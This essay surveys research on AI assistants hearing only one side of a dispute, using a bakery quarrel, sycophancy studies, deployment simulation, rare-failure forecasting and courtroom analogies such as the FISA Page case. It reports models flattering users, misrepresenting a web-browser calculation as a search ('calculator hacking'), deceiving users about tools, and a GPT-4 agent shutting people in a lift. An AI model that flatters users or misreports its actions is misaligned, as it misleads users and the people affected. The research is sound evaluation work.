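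Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary state where an airline fires a copilot for refusing to fly a plane the copilot believes is unsafe. Employers there can normally dismiss people for any reason. The state's courts have made exceptions for workers who refused to commit a crime or who helped the police, but not for workers who smoked on the premises or reported a bank's possible violations to a credit bureau. All these decisions fit a principle that protects employees who reasonably judge that an action is necessary to save lives. They also fit a principle that lets employers dismiss anyone who disobeys a reasonable, job-related order that doesn't involve a crime. The two principles give opposite results for the copilot.

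The developer's tests could leave the same gap. Suppose that in one test a partner with no claim on the business empties its account, and in another a partner collects a loan instalment on the day it falls due, with the bookkeeper's approval. The model condemns the emptied account and accepts the instalment, and the graders agree both times. It would pass both tests whether it had learned that owners may take only what they have agreed on or that an owner who is owed money may rely on the bookkeeper. If Lee took more than was due, he broke the first principle but not the second. Dana would compare her case to the emptied account, and Lee would compare it to the instalment.

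Sunstein was responding to claims about HYPO, a program that ranked earlier trade-secret cases by how closely they resembled a new one. He concluded that computers could not yet reason by analogy because they could not judge which principle was better, though he allowed that they might learn to. Current language models can propose both principles and argue for either at length, so his doubt about the software of 2001 mostly does not apply to them. But he is still right that counting shared features does not show which earlier case is closer.

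Schauer and Spellman (2017) argue instead, in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, that analogical reasoning begins with a perception of similarity, which depends on the person's knowledge and training. If they are right, a model trained on enough law might recognise the important likeness as an experienced lawyer does, without first working out a principle. This may well answer Sunstein's doubt about computers, but it doesn't help Lee much, because an experienced lawyer who had heard only from Dana might also see a partner taking the firm's money for himself.

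Stevens argues that judges always have some discretion in deciding whether a precedent binds them, and that they should consider the best legal arguments for and against a decision when they use that discretion. Comparing the cases helps a judge notice the strongest argument for following the precedent. An assistant could make the same kind of comparison with a test case, but Lee's best argument against the comparison depends partly on what he knows.

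Graders can also agree on a mark without agreeing on the reason for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, one person may support an endangered species law for nature's own sake, another to keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant could yield a medicine. Sunstein regards such agreements as a strength of legal systems because they let judges with different values decide many cases quickly and treat each other with respect.

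Red-team tests are less useful when someone wants to extend a result to another case. Suppose three graders approve when the model refuses to help Dana lock out her business partner. One is worried about the staff's wages, another believes the law gives both owners access, and the third objects to helping only because the model hasn't seen any documents. If Dana uploads her bank statements, the third grader might favor helping her while the other two still object. Their approval of the original refusal doesn't show which of these reasons the model learned, if any.

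Sunstein also describes how people can accept a general principle but disagree about particular cases. This would probably happen with a rule that the assistant should be fair to people outside the conversation. Dana and Lee could both endorse the rule and still disagree about the letter.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on interpretation. In one example, GPT-4 was asked to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. After hearing that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, it shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe. The researchers then rewrote ambiguous rules and added instructions on how to interpret them. Both changes made a panel of interpreters agree more often about 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations.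 This is useful for making a model's policy more consistent, but the interpreters all read the same scenario, so they could agree completely while all missing the same fact.

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies Sunstein's ideas to AI. He compares training data to precedent, and a model answering a new prompt to a judge deciding a new case. He proposes that people with different principles should judge the same sample cases. Where they choose the same outcome, the developer has an incompletely theorized agreement that it can use in training. Training a model this way might give it a much clearer standard of what people consider fair than simply telling it to be fair.

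Caputo recognises that this leaves Sunstein's problem of deciding which similarities are relevant. Existing work on case repositories, which are collections of examples for a model to reason from, relies on experts to choose which features matter, and nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the examples. He would prefer the public to explore and discuss a wider range of cases, which could make the choice of features more representative. It might still leave out the feature that matters most to Lee, who would be absent from the public's discussion of sample cases, as from the experts'.

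### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) go beyond counting clean results by estimating how close a model came to failing, even when it never failed. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a request for dangerous instructions may fail on the first attempt but succeed once in a thousand attempts. They call this chance of success the query's elicitation probability and estimate it for each test query.

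They convert each elicitation probability *q* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *q*), which rises with *q*. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. If one query in *n* scores above ψ, then log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to much larger values of *n*. When they used 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 86 per cent of the time.

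The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows what can happen when a test set lacks a rare kind of input that users send. For prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven language models in the study. The paper proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. This training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and also improved the forecasts for the toxic prompts.

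Another method estimates the risk from a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, sampling its answers, and correcting for how much less likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of harm of around one in 10,000.

Together, these methods repair much of the rate argument. A developer can learn about failures far too rare to appear in an ordinary test, and could even estimate how often the model would reply to Dana's exact message with a threatening letter. But the methods need a way to recognise a failure from the output. Jones and colleagues could check answers about chlorine gas for the word "bleach", whereas no word in a letter to Lee would show whether Lee had permission to take the money.

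### Replaying real conversations

Invented tests may also be unlike anything users actually write. To address this, OpenAI replays real conversations, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, delete everything after each chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a model with fixed grading instructions counts the known kinds. If the company releases the new model, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to check their forecasts.

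OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tools, and reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 7.

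The simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would grow or shrink in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half and the researchers could compare it with an older set of tests. Those tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The simulation did not beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same, partly because many barely changed. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

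Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 per cent of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations, whereas it correctly classified nearly all conventional tests. A developer therefore has less reason to worry that a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test.

This is a substantial improvement for people in Lee's position. The sample presumably contains real quarrels between partners, described in the users' own words and with their omissions. OpenAI suggests the method could measure any property of a model's behaviour, so a developer could count how often the new model takes a side without asking a question.

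Graders would have to hear from the absent partners to count how often the model takes the wrong side. OpenAI removes identifying information before it replays conversations, which protects the users but means that nobody could look for the partners. The study also left out conversations with file attachments, so the sample would not have included a quarrel in which the user uploaded the partnership agreement.

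The simulation also stops after one reply. If the new model asks Dana whether the business owed Lee money, it never receives her answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That is reassuring for the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, but less so for disputes, where a good first reply is often a question. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming and says that it can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

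### Someone to play Lee

A red team could include an opponent by having one tester play Lee while another complains about the missing $12,000. If the tester playing Lee had worked in small firms, they might even think of a bookkeeper who passed on the wrong message.

A model trained on red-team exercises could learn that this sort of thing happens, but not whether it happened at Dana's bakery, because the actor makes up the facts or takes them from a script. The actor also has no authority to settle on Lee's behalf.

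Testing can continue after release, when the cases are real. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in current use as a warning of how close a model is to failing, which would make their forecasts less dependent on old queries. A developer could go further and have a red team attack the draft of Dana's letter before she sees it. The red team would then be testing the live case itself, not a scenario that might differ from it.

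The red-teamers might object to the word "took", but they would still be reading only Dana's account. Calling Lee would probably help more than any challenge to the wording, but they would then be investigating the dispute rather than testing the model, and the improvement would come from Lee's answer. So whether anyone hears from Lee matters more than whether red-teaming happens before or after release.

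A test before release could help Lee directly in one way. A developer could train the assistant never to help cut off a partner's access until that partner has had a chance to respond, except in an emergency. Testers could check this from the conversations alone, without knowing who was right about the money. By the same arithmetic as before, 299 independent disputes without a breach would bound the breach rate at about 1 per cent. Lee would have good reason to want this test, because if the assistant then followed the rule in his case, Dana would have to ask him about the $12,000 before she locked him out, and he could tell her what the bookkeeper had said.

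## What do AI systems do when they hear one side, and can training change it?

A rule against locking people out covers only one drastic step. Dana is more likely to first ask whether she is in the right, and researchers have studied how models answer such questions. The students in Brenner and colleagues' experiments favored the side they had read. Language models may also favor the side they hear because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports.

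### One quarrel, told twice

Sycophancy is hard to detect in a single answer about a private quarrel because there is rarely a correct answer to compare it with. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each side, and checks whether the model sides with the narrator both times.

The study started with 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Readers had decided that none of these posters were. GPT-4o picked out the conflicts in which the other person had clearly done wrong and rewrote them as if that person were asking, which produced 1,591 pairs. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewrite, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say this and to call her daughter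 young and stupid. GPT-4o told both women they were not at fault, while Gemini blamed only the mother.

For the main score, the models could answer only that the narrator was or was not at fault. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model clears both the original poster and the narrator of the rewritten post. The eleven models averaged 48 per cent, ranging from 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Tossing a coin for each narrator would clear both in 25 per cent of pairs. The score can detect favouritism towards users but not bias against them, because a model that blamed every narrator would score zero.

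When the models could answer freely, they accepted both narrators' framing in 76 per cent of pairs. This figure is less reliable than the one-word verdicts, which don't need a grader, because GPT-4o graded the free answers. GPT-4o agreed well with the annotators who checked it for ELEPHANT, but less well with those in Klem and Peters (2026), *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In that study, the same grader found accepted framing in 53 per cent of a sample of replies, while the two annotators found it in 31 and 36 per cent.

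The paired accounts have another weakness, which matters more for Lee. GPT-4o wrote each second account using only the first, so the mother's version could not include anything that only the real mother knew. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short audit, also found that 52 per cent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Counting only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. If a rewrite leaves out the detail that put the mother in the wrong, a model that clears her may have read her message correctly.

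That is a flaw in a measure of sycophancy. But people often leave out damaging details when they tell their own stories, so the careless rewrites may resemble Dana's message more than the faithful ones do.

A model might therefore tell both people they did nothing wrong because it is flattering them or because they have told it different things. Suppose Lee also asked the assistant for its opinion, and mentioned the loan and the bookkeeper. A model with no tendency to flatter could tell Dana that Lee should not have taken the money, and tell Lee that he had good reason to think he could take it, because each answer would fit what that person had said. Even if training removed all of the flattery, the two answers would still conflict.

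### The tested model and the one people use

Klem and Peters gave 1,000 of the pairs to newer models in spring 2026. They tested each model through both its API (the connection programmers use) and the consumer website. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

| Model | Through the API | On the consumer website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
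| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models sided with both narrators more often on the website, while DeepSeek's did so much less often. Companies commonly add instructions to their consumer products to make them warmer, but we can't tell from the study whether these instructions caused the differences. Chance is unlikely to explain them, because the researchers ran each pair on the websites three times and got the same result every time for 91 per cent of pairs.

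This is a problem for red teams that work through the API. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96 per cent of which relied mainly on APIs. A developer could test a model thoroughly this way and still underestimate how often the chatbot on its own website will tell Dana that she is right.

The API results also show no consistent improvement over the older models in ELEPHANT. Gemini's rate was lower, Claude's and DeepSeek's were higher, and OpenAI's barely changed, although differences in the samples make small changes hard to interpret. Klem and Peters turned extended reasoning off or kept it low for three of the four models. This may matter because Wang found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cleared both narrators in 49 per cent of pairs, against 66 per cent for its ordinary model V3. Developers have released newer models since the spring, so the rates may be out of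 date.

### What agreement does to the person asking

Flattery would matter less to Lee if Dana ignored it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng and colleagues tested whether people ignore flattery. They first found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often, on average, than human advisers did. When Reddit readers had agreed that a poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

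The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up either to endorse what the participant had done or to disapprove of it. Participants who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right, or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, or about half a point.

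In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single reply. The effects were larger. Participants' sense of being right rose by 62 and 43 per cent, and their willingness to make amends fell by 28 and 21 per cent. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75 per cent of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after an endorsing one.

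These experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. Nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so some of the people who felt less inclined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Still, if Dana is in the wrong, an assistant that sides with her probably makes her less likely to admit it to Lee.

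In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the endorsing model also mentioned the other person significantly less often during the live conversations and brought up that person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies. They suggest that this narrowed participants' attention to themselves, although they did not test that explanation directly.

Dana might not notice any of this. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants were as likely to call the flattering model objective as the critical one. They also rated the flattering model's replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again. Developers often train models on this kind of preference. In several datasets used for such training, the ELEPHANT researchers found that the preferred replies were more validating and less direct than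 the rejected ones. Lee, who would never see the reply to Dana, might have rated it quite differently.

### Red-teaming with paired accounts

In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators could require audits for sycophancy before release. A red team could do this with ELEPHANT's method. The testers would invent a dispute, write an account from each side, submit the accounts in separate conversations and compare the replies. The replies would show whether the model had contradicted itself, so the testers would not need to agree on who was right. They should also count how often the model blamed both narrators. Even a model that was perfectly consistent could favour the wrong person every time.

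To test disputes like the bakery's, the testers would have to let the two versions differ as real ones do, with omitted facts on one side and private facts on the other. They should also let the model write a full reply, since a forced verdict rules out the answer "I'd need to know whether the business owed him money". They should judge letters by a different standard from verdicts. An assistant can reasonably help Dana write a demand and help Lee write a reply, just as lawyers for opposing sides do, provided that neither letter presents a disputed fact as settled. But if the assistant would help either of them lock the other out, whoever asks first gets control of the account.

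Once a test has revealed the problem, the easiest fix is an instruction. Stanford reports that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. ELEPHANT reports mixed results with instructions. Telling a model to be less validating or less indirect, when appropriate, tended to change nearly all of its replies or hardly any. ELEPHANT also tested rewriting users' posts in the third person before the model answered. GPT-4o then cleared both narrators in 35 per cent of pairs, down from 40 per cent, but the rewriting made practically no difference to the larger Llama model.

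### Training on imagined objections

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) proposes giving absent people a say during training by having the model imagine them. A frozen copy of the model reads a user's post, lists the people the advice could affect and keeps the three most relevant. For example, when a researcher asked about using AI to write peer reviews, it chose the papers' authors, the official supervising the reviews and the researcher's partner.

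The model in training then writes ten replies, some from the affected people's points of view so that the replies don't all side with the user. The frozen copy plays the user and each affected person, and decides whether that person would accept or veto each reply's stance. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone accepted over replies that anyone vetoed.

The mathematics compares an accepted reply *a* with a vetoed reply *v*. Let π(*a*) be the model's current probability of giving reply *a*, and let *r*(*a*) be the logarithm of the ratio between that probability and the probability before training. Training minimises

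−log σ(β(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*v*))) − (α/|*a*|) log π(*a*),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, |*a*| is the length of the accepted reply, and α and β are weights that the researchers choose. The first term falls as the model comes to favour the accepted reply over the vetoed one, and the second falls as the accepted reply becomes more likely in its own right. Neither term depends on who was actually at fault.

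In tests, the method reduced the share of pairs in which a model cleared both narrators from 62.9 to 26.6 per cent. Models also endorsed 34.1 per cent of the posters whom Reddit readers had blamed, down from 75.0 per cent. Training data that the researchers built with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked on one four times as large. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had written shortly before, in *FIGS*, that no training method for fixing sycophancy was yet established. This method is promising, but the researchers who tested it trained only fairly small open models, and it may not work as well on the models behind the leading assistants.

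Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that a model trained to push back may criticise users who did nothing wrong. Their own model did blame more of the innocent posters on Reddit. On the paired accounts, it blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both. It therefore seems to have given both narrators the same verdict in roughly half of the pairs, which is also how often two coin tosses would agree. (The coins would also pick the wrong narrator in a quarter of the pairs, and the model presumably did better than that.)

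How critical the model becomes depends partly on α. On a set of general advice questions, people who took a clear position endorsed the user 53 per cent of the time. The model's rate fell from 80 per cent when α was 0 to 33 per cent when it was 0.8, and the researchers chose 0.5, which gave 57 per cent. Matching the human average is a sensible target for a model's policy, but a model could match it exactly and still endorse the wrong people.

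As an odd side effect, the training also led to some replies in the voice of the other person in the story, complaining of hurt feelings. An extra round of training reduced these from 27 per cent to 5 per cent of one model's replies to users who described harmful plans.

If the frozen copy imagined Lee, its version of him might well veto the word "took". But like a tester playing Lee, the copy would not know what the bookkeeper had told him. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the imagined people may reflect stereotypes. A model that had learned mostly from stories about embezzlers might even imagine a Lee who accepts the demand letter because he knows he is guilty.

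### Real people on the red team

Developers could instead use participatory red-teaming, in which people from the groups a system affects help choose the tests and grade the answers. Suppose the red team includes Sam, whose business partner once accused him of stealing from their café. Sam knows how accused partners explain themselves, so he could probably write a more realistic second account than GPT-4o did. He might also read a letter as a threat when the other graders thought it was polite.

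The developer could go further and recruit pairs of former partners who had fallen out, and ask each to describe the quarrel without seeing the other's account. These accounts would contain real omissions and private facts. Testers could compare them and count how many of the missing facts the assistant would have discovered by questioning one partner. The developer should also recruit people whose partners did cheat them, because an assistant that had become too suspicious of its users would harm these people most.

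Sam can represent a type of person, someone whose business partner has accused him of theft. Lee fits that description, but he is also a creditor of his own firm and has staff to pay on Friday. If Sam lost his café after such an accusation, he might want the assistant to refuse to write any letter, while Lee might rather get a letter he can answer than be locked out without warning.

A lawyer could represent Lee without resembling him. Lee would tell the lawyer what happened, decide which offers to make, and find another lawyer if he was unhappy. Lee has no such control over Sam, has probably never heard of him, and would not be bound by anything Sam agreed to.

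### What a well-trained assistant could tell Dana

Pulipaka and colleagues describe good behaviour in a case much like Dana's. A team lead is angry that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects it was deliberate and asks for a draft complaint. A good assistant acknowledges the frustration, drafts a factual complaint about the delay and its effects, and explains that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. It lets the team lead decide whether to send the complaint. The assistant should keep its view if the team lead merely insists, but change it if shown a verified message in which the colleague admits to missing the deadline on purpose.

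Testers can check all of this from the conversation, so developers can train for it, though doing so remains difficult in practice. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing them. The models tended to give way, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. The researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed, so the test was probably harder than most real conversations.

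Training an assistant to stay neutral would not be enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a model this way for comparison. When a user said he had cheated on his girlfriend, it told him his feelings were valid and did not address the cheating. The *Science* study also found that people often took neutral replies as approval. To avoid taking Dana's side, the assistant should tell her plainly that it has heard only her account, ask whether the business owed Lee anything, and say how her answer would change its advice.

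In the deadline example, the assistant learns about the colleague only through what the team lead chooses to show it. It could do everything Pulipaka and colleagues ask and still never find out why the work was late. Dana's assistant has the same problem with the bookkeeper's remark.

Training could still help Dana discover it. If enough of the quarrels used in training arose from a message that a third person had passed along, the assistant might learn to suggest that Dana speak to the bookkeeper before she accuses Lee, and the bookkeeper might tell her. If the bookkeeper has left the firm or doesn't want to admit a mistake, Dana will have to ask Lee.

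## How well have courts' stand-ins for an absent party worked?

Asking Lee may take longer than Dana is willing to wait. If she believed he was about to empty the account, she could ask a judge for an emergency order freezing it, and the judge might have to decide before anyone could reach him. Lawyers call a hearing with only one side present *ex parte*. Courts also hold such hearings when a warning would defeat the purpose, as with a wiretap, or when the evidence is secret. To make up for the missing side, they have required candour from the lawyer who appears, appointed special advocates for the absent person, and consulted outside advisers called *amici curiae* (friends of the court).

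### Telling the judge the other side's facts

The duty of candour in Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires a lawyer who appears without the opposing party to tell the judge every material fact the lawyer knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". The Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes a state version with the same wording. At an ordinary hearing, the lawyer could leave most of the damaging facts to the opponent. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that without an opponent, the judge depends entirely on the lawyer for the facts and must still try to consider the absent party's position.

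The rule targets the habit that distorted the evidence in Lind and colleagues' experiment, where partisan lawyers passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side. If Dana's lawyer found the March agreement in her email, he or she would have to tell the judge. But if Dana kept the email to herself, her lawyer could follow the rule and still mislead the judge. Neither of them knows about the bookkeeper's remark, so the rule could not bring it out. The rule also covers only facts, so a lawyer who produced the March email could still argue that it had nothing to do with this withdrawal, and nobody would be there to argue that it did.

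### What the FBI left out about Carter Page

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may monitor people for intelligence purposes, and normally hears only from the government. In October 2016, the FBI asked to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom it suspected of being an agent of Russia. The court approved that application and three renewals, allowing about 11 months of surveillance in total. FBI policy required every factual statement in the applications to be "scrupulously accurate".

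The Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, later reviewed all four applications. He told the Senate that the first contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that the total had reached 17 by the last renewal (Horowitz, 2019, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*). He also pointed out that the target of an ordinary criminal wiretap may get to challenge it in court afterwards, whereas these orders had never faced such scrutiny.

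The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) lists the first seven errors. Three concerned the reliability of Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer, or of one of his sources. Steele's reports were the FBI's only basis for alleging that Page had coordinated with Russia over the election. A fourth was leaving out a denial by George Papadopoulos, another campaign adviser.

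The other three concerned things that Page himself knew. Another US agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI cited his contact with one of those officers as evidence against him. He had also told an FBI informant that he had never met or spoken to Paul Manafort, the campaign manager he had supposedly conspired with, and he had denied meeting two prominent Russians whom Steele's reports said he had met in secret.

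The court knew Page denied working with Russia, because the application mentioned news articles and a letter in which he said so. But it didn't know about these more specific denials, which investigators could have checked against particular meetings and messages.

Page could have told a judge all of this at a hearing, but the FBI could hardly have invited him without ruining the surveillance. The FBI could have told the judge instead. The Inspector General counted only errors that the FBI could have avoided with information it already had, so these were omitted facts, in the terms used for the bakery. The count excludes any private facts that only Page knew, and the 17 errors may therefore understate what the court missed by not hearing from him.

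One of the errors suggests that an assistant may not uncover omitted facts by asking questions. The government lawyer who drafted the first application asked the FBI case agent whether Page had ever had a relationship with the other agency. This was the right question, but the agent replied that the relationship was "dated" and "outside scope", although the agency had told the FBI otherwise the month before. If the assistant asked Dana whether the business owed Lee money, she might similarly reply that there was an old loan but that it wasn't relevant.

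More senior officials than usual read the first application before it went to the court, but they depended on what the FBI's investigators gave them. One official, Stuart Evans, suspected that Steele's research had a political motive, and his persistent questions led to a footnote in the application about that possibility. He could see this weakness in the source without talking to Page, but he had no similar reason to suspect that Page had been helping another agency.

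Horowitz did not speculate about whether accurate applications would have led to a different decision. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone, but he considered their explanations unsatisfactory.

His office then checked 29 applications about other people and found problems with every one, as Setzer (2020) reports in *Justice Department Inspector General Finds Broader Pattern of Errors in FISA Applications*. Four had missing files, and the other 25 contained errors or facts without adequate support. A poorly supported fact may still be true, so these problems were not necessarily as serious as those in Page's case, but they make it hard to treat his case as an isolated one.

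The FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective steps in December 2019. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reports that the FBI expected them to solve the problem. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds 'material errors or omissions' in 2019 FISA applications* reports that the Justice Department also planned to increase its oversight posts by half. The department later found serious errors in applications from 2019, but we can't tell from those errors whether steps ordered at the end of that year worked.

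### A lawyer who can't talk to the client

Britain has gone further than requiring candour by giving the absent person a lawyer. Under a 2005 law, the government could impose a control order on anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The strictest orders came close to house arrest. When the evidence was secret, the judge examined it in a closed session without the suspect or their own lawyers, but a special advocate attended on the suspect's behalf.

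The special advocate first met the suspect and discussed the allegations the government had made openly. The advocate then read the secret evidence, and after that could communicate with the suspect only with the court's permission. According to *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*, a 2009 Court of Appeal decision, the advocate then considered whether the suspect should get more documents or a summary (a "gist"), made submissions to the judge, and tested the evidence. But an advocate who found a damaging claim in the secret file usually could not ask the suspect about it.

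The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) examined the special advocate procedure after complaints from people whom Britain had detained under an earlier law. The judges thought special advocates could be an important safeguard, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. For example, a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates could give his advocate an alibi without seeing the evidence. If the government made only general assertions and the decision depended on secret evidence, he could not answer and the hearing was unfair. The case summary *A and Others v The United Kingdom* records that the procedure had violated the rights of four applicants but not of five others.

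Four months later, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this ruling to control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). The government had openly alleged that AF had links with Islamist extremists, and he had shown that his links with the people it named were innocent. Everyone agreed that the open evidence did not justify suspecting him, so the case against him depended on the secret evidence. The trial judge found that AF's special advocates had done all they reasonably could without his instructions, but had been ineffective. Another man, AE, learned of an allegation that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree", which was too vague for him to do much more than deny it.

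The Lords ruled that suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions, however strong the secret evidence was. The government had to disclose that much or stop relying on the evidence.

The special advocates told the Lords that they agreed with a judge's account, in an earlier case, of the limits of their role. They could usually test whether the evidence was reliable and consistent, suggest innocent interpretations, and argue that the case as a whole was weak. Without instructions, they could not supply facts that contradicted the central allegations, and they might not even be able to guess the suspect's position. A suspect who knew the allegations could also give an advocate information in confidence and let the advocate decide whether to use it.

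The judges disagreed about how often hearing the suspect's answer would change a result. In the Court of Appeal, Sedley had called it "seductively easy" to believe that a case has no answer after hearing only one side. He thought most lawyers had seen apparently solid evidence collapse within ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination. In the House of Lords, Hoffmann replied that such reversals were rare, and he accepted the European ruling only because it bound the United Kingdom. Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, doubted that the old approach carried a significant risk of unjust results, since the government needed to show only reasonable suspicion. But he recognised that this low threshold was also a danger, because a judge might see grounds for suspicion in facts that the suspect could have explained.

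Hoffmann may be right about ordinary trials, but ordinary trials are an imperfect guide to secret ones. A lawyer who expects cross-examination has a strong reason to check the evidence first and drop claims that won't survive. That reason is weaker in a closed hearing, and if the suspect never learns of an allegation, nobody finds out whether he could have answered it.

Britain later replaced control orders with different restrictions on terrorism suspects. According to a judgment on Lexploria, a legal research site, the new system also uses secret evidence and special advocates.

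### Friends of the surveillance court

In 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed secret American surveillance programmes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved. President Obama acknowledged the concern that a judge in such cases "only hears one side of the story". *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) explains that reformers proposed a stronger adversarial element, but Congress settled for amici in 2015. The court must appoint one when an application involves a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds that inappropriate, and it may appoint one in other cases. The court's list, *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*, includes a law professor, partners in law firms and several technology specialists.

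The U.S. Code's *Title 50* limits an amicus to the issues the court identifies and the materials it considers relevant. An amicus can argue for Americans' privacy and civil liberties but doesn't act for the person under surveillance, who usually doesn't know about the case. The 2015 law was in force when the FBI applied to monitor Page, but the government was still the only party in those proceedings. The errors in his case were about facts specific to him, and an application can contain many such errors without raising a new question of law.

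Patel and Koreh examined the published record of the first five years and called it "mixed at best". The court had not appointed amici in several cases that seemed to raise obviously new legal questions. When it did appoint them, it mostly rejected their arguments. It forced the government to change its practices only when evidence of rule-breaking was overwhelming, and most of those changes were modest. However, the judges had to answer civil-liberties arguments in detail, and outsiders could criticise those answers in the published decisions.

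Losing most of the arguments doesn't prove the amici were useless. They may have been wrong about the law in some cases, and the government may have acted more carefully because it expected an objection. But reformers had hoped amici would persuade the court to impose serious limits on surveillance, and Patel and Koreh conclude that this mostly did not happen.

Congress strengthened the system in 2024. The court must now normally appoint an amicus when it reviews the rules for Section 702, a programme that collects the communications of foreigners abroad and inevitably picks up some Americans' messages. Title 50 also provides for attorneys to review applications to monitor individual Americans. They give the judge a written analysis of the application's weaknesses and whether its evidence is sufficient, and can recommend that the government supply more information. Officials who engage in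 intentional misconduct before the court face at least suspension without pay.

A reviewing attorney would have been more useful in Page's case than an expert on privacy law. The attorney might have noticed how much of the application depended on Steele and asked for corroboration. But an attorney who read only the application would have been no more able than Evans to discover Page's work for the other agency. The new penalties might not have helped either, because Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had intended to mislead.

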